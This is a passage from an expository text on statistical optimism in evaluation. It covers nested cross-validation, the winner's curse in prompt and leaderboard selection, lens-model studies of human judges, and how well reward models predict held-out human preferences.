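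1. She divides the pairs into five outer folds, keeping all the pairs from one prompt together.
2. She sets one outer fold aside and runs an ordinary five-fold cross-validation of all 20 settings on the other 800 pairs.
3. She fits a model to those 800 pairs with the best setting and scores it on the fold she set aside.
4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 for each outer fold and averages the five scores. This average is the one to report.
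5. To get the model she will use, she runs the ordinary cross-validation on all 1,000 pairs and fits the winning setting to all of them.

The five outer rounds may choose five different settings, so the average estimates how well the whole procedure of tuning and fitting works. The final model is one product of that procedure. Steps 1 to 4 take 505 training runs, compared with 100 for ordinary cross-validation.

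In Varma and Simon's noise data, the true error is 50%, but nested cross-validation gave shrunken centroids an average error of 54.2%. They attribute the extra 4.2 points to fitting each model to 39 patients instead of 40, but the number of patients doesn't change the true error on noise. A more likely cause is that they left out one patient at a time from two equal groups. Leaving a patient out makes that patient's group the smaller one, so a classifier that leans toward the larger group is wrong more than half the time. When they gave ten genes a real difference between the groups, the nested estimate for the support vector machine was 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%. Here, a smaller training set could explain some of the gap.

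*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* also used noise, but tried other sample sizes. Nested cross-validation and a simple train/test split gave chance-level estimates at every sample size. Only methods that pooled the training and test data overestimated performance.

### Choosing a model and reporting its score

A biased score can still lead to the right choice. If tuning inflates every candidate's score by five points, the best candidate comes first, but its published score is five points too high. Inflation affects the choice when it raises some candidates' scores more than others.

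In 2010, Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot compared a simple and a flexible version of one classifier. The simple version had a single parameter for how quickly similarity between cases falls with distance, and the flexible version had a separate parameter for every input variable. The flexible version had the lower error in ordinary cross-validation, but in nested cross-validation the simple version was significantly better on seven of 13 datasets and the flexible version on only one. The flexible version had more parameters to tune, so it could fit more of the noise in the cross-validated score.

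Wainer and Cawley (2018) found in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* that nesting often makes little difference to which algorithm is chosen. They split each of 115 datasets in half six times, used both ordinary and nested cross-validation to choose an algorithm on one half, and tested the choices on the other. The two methods chose the same algorithm in 71% of cases when there were three strong algorithms to choose from, and in 62% when there were 12.

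When the choices differed, the accuracies were usually close. Wainer and Cawley compared the difference in accuracy with a threshold of irrelevance, based on the gap between the nested estimate and the accuracy on the other half. The average difference was 0.4 percentage points below the threshold. The threshold was strict enough to detect a poor strategy. Always using random forests, the best algorithm overall, gave an accuracy that differed from that of the nested choice by 1.1 points more than the threshold.

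These results agree with the 2010 example because none of the 12 algorithms had more than three tuning parameters. Wainer and Cawley say they are less confident about comparisons between algorithms with very different numbers of parameters, such as deep networks. Even in their own data, gradient boosting, which had one more parameter than its two closest rivals, ranked first by ordinary cross-validation but third by nested cross-validation.

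A developer who compares a few reward models with two or three settings each can therefore probably use ordinary cross-validation to choose one. She still needs nested cross-validation or fresh labels to report the winner's score.

### Prompt selection and the effective number of candidates

Developers of language-model systems often write or generate many prompts, score them on a few labelled items and keep the best. *ESPO* (2026), a method for improving prompts automatically, chooses among about ten candidates using only 30 items. If all ten are truly 70% accurate, each score has a standard error of 8.4 points, and if the errors are independent, the best score will overstate accuracy by 12.9 points on average.

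*ESPO* draws 20 bootstrap samples from the 30 items and chooses the prompt that wins most often, to reduce the role of luck. But all the samples come from the same 30 items, so a prompt that happens to suit those items will win most of the samples too. Drawing more samples makes it clearer which prompt is best on the 30 items but adds no evidence about other items.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (preprint, August 2026) measured the bias with two small open models and three text-classification tasks. It recorded which items the models answered correctly with each prompt, so it could simulate the selection repeatedly without running the models again. It varied the number of candidates from 1 to 100 and the number of items from 20 to 200. The bias grew with the number of candidates and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of items. With 100 candidates and 100 items,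 it reached 8.8 percentage points on the Subj task.

The candidates were far from independent. The preprint estimated that a pool of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones, and two different estimates of this effective number agreed. One of them, the participation ratio, measures how strongly the candidates' results correlate. If all $K$ candidates have the same variance and every two have the same correlation $\rho$, it equals

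$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho^2}$$

For 100 candidates with a correlation of 0.5, the ratio gives an effective number of 3.9, but the winner's score is inflated by more than the best of four independent scores would be. With 100 items, the standard error is at most five points, so four independent candidates would produce a bias of at most 5.1 points, while the bias measured in the preprint was 8.8 points. Shared errors lower the effective number, but only the part of the error specific to each candidate inflates the winning score. With a correlation of 0.5, that part produces a bias of $\sqrt{0.5}\times 2.51$, or 1.77 standard errors, the same as 16 independent candidates would. At five points per standard error, the bias is 8.9 points.

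Prompts written by a language model were much less varied than the rest. Their effective number was 1.7% to 4.1% of their actual number, compared with 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases or mutations. But this percentage also falls as a group grows, even if the correlation stays the same, so the comparison is fair only between groups of similar size.

The preprint also compared the bias from simulated simple selection with the bias from a real search by EvoPromptGA, a program that generates new prompts from the most successful ones. With the same numbers of candidates and items, the bias of the real search was within the 90% prediction range on all three tasks. Adapting to earlier scores seems to have added little to the ordinary winner's curse, at least in that search.

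### Six ways to report the winning prompt

The preprint compared six ways of reporting the winner's accuracy:

- report the original score;
- choose on one part of the items and score on the rest;
- subtract a worst-case allowance for luck, based on the actual number of candidates;
- subtract the same kind of allowance, based on the effective number;
- use cross-fitting;
- estimate the bias with a bootstrap and subtract it.

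The allowance based on the effective number matched or beat every other method on mean squared error, which penalizes both bias and noise. It also had less bias and better coverage of 90% intervals than the allowance based on the actual number, which subtracted so much that it was worse than no correction.

A standard formula for such an allowance is the standard error times $\sqrt{2\ln K}$, where $K$ is the number of candidates. With a standard error of five points, the allowance is 15.2 points for 100 candidates and 7.9 points for an effective number of 3.5. The smaller allowance is close to the measured 8.8 points partly because two errors offset each other. The effective number is too low for this purpose, but the formula overestimates the bias when $K$ is small.

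The preprint also compares ways to divide a fixed budget between more prompts and more items. When accuracy was already near its ceiling, the best split put almost the whole budget into items. When there was room to improve, trying more prompts continued to help, even though most of them were similar.

### A bootstrap correction for close races

Bootstrap corrections have trouble when several candidates are nearly tied. An ordinary bootstrap treats the small gaps between the observed scores as real, although luck may have produced them. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, therefore use smaller samples, in which noise is large compared with those gaps. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, their method works as follows:

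1. Draw 268 tasks at random with replacement and find the model with the highest score on them.
2. Subtract that model's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{268/500}$, because scores on 500 tasks are less noisy, and subtract the result from the leader's published score.

The method scores every model on the same sampled tasks, so it accounts for models that fail on the same ones. Xu and colleagues tested it on 100 artificial benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. On average, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high before the correction and 0.21 after. The typical error (root mean square) fell less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because subtracting the average bias doesn't remove the noise in a particular winner's score.

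They also split the tasks of 14 real benchmarks in half 200 times, chose the winner on one half and checked its score on the other. The average error for the winner fell from 2.38 to 0.73 points. These errors are larger because half a benchmark gives noisier scores.

The two leaders among the 173 models on SWE-bench Verified both scored 79.2%, which was an estimated 0.90 points too high. If all 173 models had been equally good and their errors independent, the overstatement would have been about 4.9 points. Still, seven of the 13 new records set in 2025 beat the previous record by less than 0.90 points. Xu and colleagues warn that their method can leave some bias, or correct too much, when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise.

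A corrected score does not show whether the winner is the best model. *The Leaderboard Lottery* tested this on data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The reported winner was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. The paper recommends reporting a set of plausible winners. In its tests, this set contained the best model at least 95% of the time.

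### SIREN and the choice of what to report

A developer who has tuned a system automatically may want to know how well its shortlist of prompts will do on new questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a protocol for this called SIREN:

1. The tuning program searches for prompts on its own set of items, and the developer freezes the resulting shortlist.
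2. She takes a separate pool of items and divides it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. She scores every prompt on the scoring half and converts the scores into weights, with more weight for better prompts.
4. She scores the prompts on the held-out half and takes their weighted average.
5. She repeats steps 2 to 4 ten times with new random halves and averages the results.

To compute confidence intervals, SIREN randomly reweights the items 2,000 times and accounts for each item's influence on both the weights and the held-out scores. Using weights instead of picking a single winner makes the intervals more reliable near ties. In a simulation, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with weights, but as little as 89.8% of the time with a single winner.

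The weights barely favor the better prompts, however. Each is proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the prompt's accuracy between 0 and 1. With two prompts at 40% and 30%, the better one is weighted 52.5% and the other 47.5%. The result is therefore close to the shortlist's average accuracy, and a developer who deploys only the best prompt should expect higher accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues tuned 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, using two tuning programs and four budgets. They compared each reported score with a reference value computed by SIREN's weighting rule. The best prompt's score on the full pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, depending on the subject and the tuning program. SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points of it. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the best prompt's gap reflects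 both optimism and the difference between the two reporting rules.

Another of their comparisons gives a better estimate of the optimism. They repeatedly picked the best prompt on one half of the pool, scored it on the other half, and averaged those scores. The best prompt's score on the full pool was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average for each of the four combinations of subject and tuning program. This gap still slightly exaggerates the optimism, because choosing on half the items leads to slightly worse prompts.

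The choice of reference can also change whether tuning appears to help. For Yi-1.5, the default prompt scored 19.6% on mathematics. After tuning at one of the budgets, the weighted reference was 19.3%, so Zhang and colleagues counted any reported improvement as a mistake. Yet prompts chosen on one half of the pool averaged 21.1% on the other half, which suggests that the best prompt was better than the default.

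### Comparing validation gains with luck

An easier check for a developer is to compare a validation gain with what luck alone would produce. In October 2026, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues did this in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* for two programs that use a language model to analyse mistakes and rewrite instructions. GEPA rewrites prompts, and SkillOpt edits a document of advice that accompanies each question. The researchers used both to try to improve DeepSeek V4 Flash on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

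If no candidate is better than the original prompt, the expected gain of the best of $k$ candidates on $n$ items is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation, across items, of the difference between the new and the original score. This formula is too high for small $k$: for nine candidates, it gives 2.10 standard errors where the exact value is 1.49. Giummarra and colleagues therefore also simulated the best of $k$ gains by randomly flipping the signs of the differences, after subtracting their mean.

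| Program and task | Items | Candidates | Validation gain | Gain from luck alone: median (95th percentile) | Change on held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | +1.3 | 2.6 (4.6) | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | +0.8 | 5.9 (9.1) | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | +6.0 | 6.2 (9.8) | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | +6.0 | 1.9 (4.9) | +4.4 |

In these four runs, only the gain above the 95th percentile carried over to new questions. GEPA and SkillOpt both gained six points on MATH-500, but SkillOpt tried more candidates on fewer items, and nearly all of its gain disappeared.

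Runs with a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, show why Giummarra and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a rule for accepting changes. SkillOpt raised the validation score on HotpotQA by 15.6 points, but the held-out score fell by 3.2. A gain that large would have been well above the 95th percentile in the DeepSeek run. Either the noise was much larger this time, or something other than selection caused the fall. On MATH-500, SkillOpt's validation gain was again six points, but this time 3.6 of them carried over to the held-out score.

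### When cross-fitting makes optimism worse

Splitting the data can also backfire if the analyst does it for only one step. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) studies rules for deciding who receives a limited treatment, such as which 20% of customers should get a special offer. An analyst learns the rule from past records and uses the same records to estimate how well it would work.

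A common estimate, called doubly robust, starts with a model's prediction of each customer's outcome under the rule. If the customer's past treatment matches the rule, the estimate adds the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, divided by the probability of that treatment. Suppose a customer whose treatment matched the rule had a 50% chance of receiving it, and spent $60 but would normally spend $50. A model fitted to data that includes this customer might predict $54, which gives an estimate of $54 + 2\times 6$, or $66. Cross-fitting, which predicts each customer's outcome with a model fitted only to other customers, gives a more accurate prediction of $50, but the estimate becomes $50 + 2\times 10$, or $70, which is further from the true $50.

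The rule tends to pick customers whose past results were lucky, so the errors from good and bad luck don't cancel out as they would without selection. In eight simulated settings where the ordinary estimate was clearly too high, cross-fitting only the outcome model increased the error by 16% to 36%.

Li's remedy is to hold out each fold in turn, relearn the rule from the remaining data, and test it on the held-out fold. This reduced the bias by 58% to 92%. As in nested cross-validation, the resulting estimate describes the learning procedure, not the particular rule learned from all the data. In three datasets from randomized trials, the ordinary estimate showed no material optimism for the remedy to correct.

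A developer could make the same mistake if she trained a reward model on a set of ratings, used it to choose among answers, and then evaluated its choices with the same ratings. If she also used a second model to predict the ratings, cross-fitting only that model would not remove the link between the choices and the ratings.

### From simulated scores to human preferences

The labels in these studies were random numbers, simulated outcomes or answers to questions with a correct solution, so none of the studies measured agreement with human preferences. Chance probably affects scores on preference labels more, because people disagree about them. On 100 items, the standard error is 2.2 points for a score of 95% and 4.6 points for a score of 70%. The bias from choosing the best of several equally good candidates would therefore be about twice as large at 70%, if the candidates' errors were equally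 correlated in both cases.

Most of the simulations also treat items as independent. If 100 preference pairs come from 25 prompts, four pairs each, and a model always gets all four pairs from a prompt right or all four wrong, the test gives only as much information as 25 independent pairs. The standard error and the winner's curse both double.

The size of a bias is therefore harder to generalize from a simulation than its cause. Li repeated part of the benchmark on records of 11,400 pairs of twins, which contained the actual outcomes for both twins. Cross-fitting only the outcome model again made the estimate more optimistic, but the simulations' thresholds for flagging unreliable estimates did not work on the twin data.

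## Studies that modelled individual human judges and tested the models on new cases

Psychologists have long fitted equations to the judgments of individual people. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, who suggested using linear models to find out what corn judges looked for. In some later studies each judge rated hundreds of cases, so researchers could fit a model to some of the ratings and test it on the rest.

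### Policy capturing and the lens-model equation

Psychologists call the method policy capturing. They regress a judge's ratings on the cues and call the weights her "policy", though the equation doesn't have to describe how she thinks. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reports that for many clinical decisions such an equation predicts a judge about as well as her own repeated ratings would.

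A model can match a judge closely even if the judge is usually mistaken about the cases. The lens-model equation keeps these two things apart. In the version that Goldberg used, a judge's validity $r_a$, which is the correlation between her ratings and the true outcomes, is

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The terms on the right are also correlations:

- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the predictions of the equation fitted to them.
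- $R_e$ is the correlation between the true outcomes and the predictions of a second equation, fitted to the outcomes.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two equations' predictions.
- $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the ratings and the outcomes that the equations leave unexplained.

Only $R_s$ measures how well a model agrees with the person it imitates. Researchers usually call it the judge's consistency, although it also falls if the judge consistently follows a nonlinear rule. Like any score computed on the same cases used to fit the model, it is too high on average.

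If the fitted equation replaces the judge, $R_s$ becomes 1 and the second term disappears, so validity becomes $GR_e$. Perfect consistency adds $GR_e(1-R_s)$ to validity, but dropping the second term loses the contribution of whatever the judge knows that a linear equation can't express.

### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Goldberg reanalysed data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven American hospitals and clinics. All 861 patients had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and been diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using only the patient's scores on 11 MMPI scales. Goldberg fitted a separate regression to each clinician's ratings and checked whether the clinician's ratings or the model's predictions correlated better with the hospital diagnoses.

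On average, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08. Average validity rose from 0.28 for the clinicians to 0.31 for their models, because the models' perfect consistency added about 0.07 and the loss of nonlinear knowledge subtracted nearly 0.05.

He then built the models from smaller and smaller parts of the data and compared them with the clinicians on the remaining patients. He also did this separately for 200 patients from one setting, where the clinicians had been most accurate.

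| Patients | Profiles used to build each model | Profiles used for the comparison | Models more valid than their clinician | Average lead of the models, in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All settings | 861 | the same 861 | 86% | 0.03 |
| All settings | 430 | 431 | 86% | 0.03 |
| All settings | 215 | 646 | 79% | 0.02 |
| All settings | 123 | 738 | 79% | 0.02 |
| All settings | 86 | 775 | 72% | 0.02 |
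| One setting | 200 | the same 200 | 100% | 0.05 |
| One setting | 66 | 134 | 97% | 0.04 |
| One setting | 50 | 150 | 86% | 0.02 |
| One setting | 33 | 167 | 62% | 0.01 |

The shares fall from 86% to 72%, and from 100% to 62%, because weights estimated from fewer ratings are less accurate, which makes the models worse. Even the rows that reuse the same patients are almost free of optimism, because the table compares models and clinicians with the diagnoses, which the regressions never used. The falls therefore do not measure the optimism in the original result. They also make the change look larger than it is, because many of the leads were tiny to begin with.

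Goldberg did not report how well the models agreed with the clinicians on new patients, but Browne's formula for regression shrinkage gives an estimate. In the setting with 200 patients, $R_s$ averaged 0.84. An equation fitted to 33 of a clinician's ratings should correlate at about 0.89 with those ratings and at about 0.75 with her ratings of new patients, so the first correlation would overstate agreement on new patients by 0.14. With 86 of the 861 profiles, the two correlations are about 0.80 and 0.73. With all 861, they differ by less than 0.01.

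Goldberg's results offer a check on this estimate. If noisy weights lower a model's correlation with its clinician from 0.83 (the estimated limit for a linear equation) to 0.75, they should lower its correlation with the diagnoses proportionally, from 0.48 to about 0.43. The models built from 33 profiles had an average correlation of 0.44 with the diagnoses.

Modelling did not help when Goldberg averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient and then modelled the average. The average rating had a validity of 0.35, and the model of it had a validity of 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency that modelling would have removed, and the model also left out the nonlinear part of the clinicians' judgement.

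The result also depends on how the researcher codes the cues. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. Libby found that 77% of the officers did better than their models. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, which had very skewed distributions, and found that 72% of the models did better than the officers. He had a sound statistical reason for the change, but he made it after Libby published his result, so new firms would have given a fairer test.

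### Regression weights and equal weights

*Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports a test of linear models with random weights. Dawes had an assistant build 10,000 models for each of several datasets, with weights drawn at random except that every cue counted in the sensible direction. On average, these models did about as well as the models of the judges, or better. This changed Dawes's mind about Goldberg's result, which had seemed to show that a regression extracts a clinician's expertise and leaves out the errors she makes on bad days.

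Dawes and Corrigan published the comparison in 1974, and Dawes reprinted it in 1979. All the figures are correlations with the true outcome:

| Outcome | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
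| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Oregon faculty's ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

The last two columns compare the regression's correlation on the cases used to fit it with its correlation on new cases. With 861 patients and 11 scales, the regression had 78 cases per weight, and its correlation did not fall on new cases. For the grades of 90 Illinois students, it had 10 cues, or nine cases per weight, and its correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.57.

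The faculty ratings are the most relevant example for preference models, because the outcome is a human opinion. Professors rated 111 graduate students on a five-point scale, and a regression predicted the ratings from test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The correlation was 0.54 on the students used for fitting but 0.38 when Dawes fitted the weights to half the sample and tested them on other students, so the share of variation explained fell from 29% to 14%. Browne's formula predicts a smaller drop in the correlation, to about 0.50. But with about 55 students in each half, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so chance could explain the difference.

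A model with equal weights has no optimism from fitting, because the researcher only puts the cues on a common scale, reverses any for which a low value is good, and adds them up. Changing one student's grade would not change the prediction for that student, so the covariance in Efron's formula is zero. The correlation of 0.60 for the Illinois students is therefore a fair estimate for new students from the same source, apart from sampling error. This holds only if the researcher chose the cues and their directions without looking at the outcomes.

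Fixing the weights in advance avoids overstating agreement, but the model then can't improve with more data. For the 861 patients, equal weights reached 0.34 and regression reached 0.46. Dawes cites simulations suggesting that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per cue to outperform equal weights on new cases.

Random and equal weights do well because moderate changes in weights barely alter a model's predictions. If two cues $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ still correlate at 0.80. A model can therefore agree closely with a judge without weighing the cues as she does. In the 1972 paper, Dawes concluded that linear models are useful for decisions but are "lousy models of human judgment", because they fit almost any data.

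Such a model can also fail under distribution shift even when its agreement score is not overstated. If the cues $X$ and $Y$ correlate at 0.8 in the test cases, the two equations correlate at 0.98, and a test could hardly show which one a judge follows. In cases where the cues correlate at −0.5, the equations correlate at only 0.5. Similarly, a reward model's learned preference for long answers could go unnoticed if the longer answers in the test are usually better.

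### Nonlinear models of judges

Many clinicians believed that they read MMPI profiles as patterns, which a weighted sum would miss. Adding terms for patterns to a linear model of a judge never worsens its fit to her existing ratings, so a researcher has to test the model on new ratings to find out whether those terms describe anything about how she judges.

In *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, Rorer simulated 11 members of a medical school's admissions committee. Each used a known rule to rate the same 64 applicants, who were described by three cues. For example, one member multiplied two cues together, and another used the applicant's lowest score. Rorer added enough random error that a member's ratings on two occasions would correlate at 0.60. He fitted a linear model and a quadratic one, which adds squares and products of the cues, and tested both against a second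 set of ratings of the same applicants.

On the ratings used for fitting, the quadratic model did better than the linear model for all 11 judges, with an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.69. On the second set, the averages were 0.69 and 0.66, and the quadratic model was ahead for five judges, level for two and behind for four. Its average lead fell from 0.083 to 0.025, so about 70% of the original lead had come from fitting noise. The exceptions were judges whose rules were far from linear, such as the one who went by the lowest score, for whom the lead was 0.15 on both sets. The drops would probably have been larger with new applicants, since the second set changed only the random errors.

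Most of the models also predicted the second set of ratings better than the first set did. Only two of the 11 linear models scored below 0.60, the judges' agreement with themselves. Wigton (1988) reports the same pattern for real experts: linear models usually predict their future decisions better than the experts themselves do. A judge's agreement with herself, like agreement between annotators, is therefore not an upper limit for a model.

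Studies of real judges up to the early 1970s found little benefit from nonlinear models. Summarizing ten years of work at several institutions, Rorer says that linear models predicted judges' decisions about as well as anything else researchers had tried. Goldberg interpreted the small positive $C$ in his data as a sign of slight nonlinear skill, and pointed to a 1968 study by Wiggins and Hoffman that compared three types of model. In 1971 he looked for the source of that skill. According to Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, Goldberg tested 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians used, and only one was significantly related to the diagnoses after allowing for the linear model, compared with about three expected by chance.

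Ganzach had more success by starting with the clinicians' ratings. In *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, he reanalysed Meehl's data and found that models which included the scatter of a patient's scores fitted the ratings better than a linear model. Scatter measures how far the scores on related scales lie from their average. Clinicians rated a patient with one very high and one low score on the psychotic scales, and therefore more scatter, as more psychotic than a patient with two moderate scores. With 861 profiles, two useless extra terms would raise R squared by only about 0.001, so overfitting could not explain a noticeable improvement.

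In the 1998 article he tested the scatter rules by fitting the weights to Meehl's 861 patients and predicting the diagnoses of about 400 others. The correlation between predictions and diagnoses was 0.41 for the best linear model and 0.45 with scatter added. When he fitted the weights to the smaller group and tested them on Meehl's patients, adding scatter raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.46. The first test is cleaner because he had found the rules in ratings of Meehl's patients. Both tests measured how well the models predicted diagnoses, so they don't show how much of the scatter models' better agreement with the clinicians would hold on new ratings.

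### Shrinkage in a typical study

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), the largest collection of studies that model individual judges, covers lens-model results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. On average, each task had 19 participants, who made 88 judgments each. The mean of $R_s$, the correlation between a judge's judgments and the model's predictions of them, was 0.80. The judges' validity averaged 0.55 and that of their models 0.64. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that only new cases can really test a model of a judge. The statistics they collected came mostly without such tests, so they do not measure shrinkage directly.

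Browne's formula suggests that the overstatement is typically small for a long task with few cues, but can be very large for a short task with many. If an equation correlates 0.80 with the 88 judgments it was fitted to, its expected correlation with new judgments is 0.79 with three cues and 0.76 with eight. If it was fitted to only 25 judgments, the expected correlation is 0.74 with three cues and 0.55 with eight. A quarter of the tasks had 25 judgments per person or fewer.

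### Held-back choices in consumer research

Market researchers usually have even fewer judgments per person. In a choice-based conjoint survey, each respondent chooses repeatedly between products that differ in price, brand and other features, and the researcher estimates how much weight the respondent gives each feature. Suppose a respondent makes 12 choices between pairs of phones, and the model has six weights. Even if she tossed a coin for every choice, there would be a 50% chance, by Cover's result on random labels, that some set of weights reproduced all 12.

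Researchers usually test a model by holding back a few choices from fitting and reporting the hit rate, the share of those choices that the model predicts correctly. They also often use a shrinkage estimate, which pulls each respondent's weights toward the average of all respondents.

A hit rate on held-back choices is not inflated by fitting, but it can still mislead. If 300 respondents all see the same two held-back pairs, the survey yields 600 choices but tests only two comparisons between phones. If 80% of people prefer the same phone in each pair, a model that ignores individual tastes and always predicts the popular phone has a hit rate of 80%. Selection also inflates the hit rate if the researcher tries several models and reports the one that scores best on the held-back choices. Repeating a question later in the survey shows how often people contradict themselves, which indicates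 how high a hit rate is possible.

### From eleven cues to a reward model

The reward model most comparable to the models in these studies is a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. With 4,096 weights and 50,000 labelled pairs, it has about 12 pairs per weight, slightly more than the regression for the Illinois students and far fewer than Goldberg's models of clinicians. This ratio alone doesn't show how much agreement is overstated, because a choice between two answers carries less information than a rating on an 11-step scale, and a language model's features overlap heavily, whereas psychologists chose a handful of cues in advance. The ratio is an even poorer guide when developers adjust the whole language model.

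A rule that developers fix before seeing any labels, such as always picking the longer answer, is a useful counterpart to equal weights. Because the rule isn't fitted to the training pairs, its score on them is a fair estimate of its score on new pairs from the same source. Suppose the rule agrees with people on 62% of pairs, and a reward model scores 75% on its training pairs and 64% on new ones. The model leads the rule by 13 points on the training pairs but by only two on new pairs.

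Goldberg always tested a clinician's model on the same clinician. His results show how well a model predicts that clinician's judgments of new cases, but not how well it predicts a colleague's, and more ratings from each clinician would not have changed this. A reward model also has to predict the preferences of people who labelled none of its training data, and their tastes may differ from those of the annotators.

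## Experiments that held back human preferences from reward models

### Labellers who produced no training data

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports OpenAI's test of how well its reward models predict the preferences of people who labelled none of their training data. OpenAI divided the InstructGPT labellers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. Accuracy was 72.4% (±0.4) for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% (±0.9) for those in the held-out group.

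If the 72.4% includes pairs that the models had trained on, part of the 2.8-point gap comes from testing on training data, and the rest comes from testing against different people's preferences. If it covers only new pairs, the difference in people explains the whole gap. Neither effect was large in either case.

The people in the five groups were probably more alike than a chatbot's users are. OpenAI chose about 40 contractors with a screening test, gave them the same detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A separate set of labellers, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test, ranked the chatbots' answers much as the original labellers did. Those rankings are evidence in the finished chatbot's favour, but they don't measure how accurately the reward model predicts the new labellers' preferences.

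### Overlapping pairs from one ranking

When OpenAI shuffled together pairs from the same ranking, the reward model overfit within a single pass over the data. With nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass updates the model on the same text eight times. OpenAI fixed this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into a single update. Validation accuracy improved, and the model needed to process each answer only once.

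*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) measures a similar problem. Scientists rated five AI-generated hypotheses related to their own papers for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Five ratings yield up to ten pairs, many of which follow from the others. When the researchers trained a reward model on all of them, its accuracy was near 90% on the training pairs but below 60% on test pairs, so the training accuracy overstated the model's agreement with scientists by about 30 points.

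They then kept only four pairs per scientist, each linking one hypothesis to the next on the list. The resulting model had much smaller gaps between training and test accuracy. Training accuracy was 68% for both novelty and feasibility, while test accuracy averaged 63% and 61% across four scientific fields. For probability, test accuracy averaged 66%, three points above training accuracy. Optimism can't explain test accuracy above training accuracy, so the training and test pairs probably differed in difficulty too. The researchers also compared five language models by test accuracy before choosing one to build on, which may have raised the final test scores slightly through the winner's curse.

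### The same pair in and out of the training data

An average gap doesn't show which pairs cause it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured the gap for individual pairs in two public datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 users, who compared answers from 21 chatbots. From Community Alignment, the study used an English-language selection of about 137,000 pairs from 770 users, with all answers from a single model.

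For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from the other five. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model gives to the answer the user preferred in pair $i$, the counterfactual memorisation of that pair is

$$\text{CM}_i=\mathbb{E}[p_i \mid i\text{ in training}]-\mathbb{E}[p_i \mid i\text{ held out}]$$

A pair that gets an average probability of 0.9 from the 20 models and 0.4 from the other five has a memorisation of 0.5. The average memorisation over all pairs is close to optimism as defined earlier, but uses probabilities instead of the share of correct choices.

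Verhoeven and colleagues held out all of a user's pairs together, so the measure includes the benefit of training on the same user's other choices. They report that the measure varies much more among a single user's pairs than between users, which suggests that users' tastes don't explain why some pairs score much higher than others. Training on a user's tastes could still raise the measure a little for all of that user's pairs.

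Most pairs received high probabilities even when held out, and few were strongly memorised. To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, the researchers related the memorisation measure to features of the answers, users and conversations. These features explained 39% of the measure's variation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

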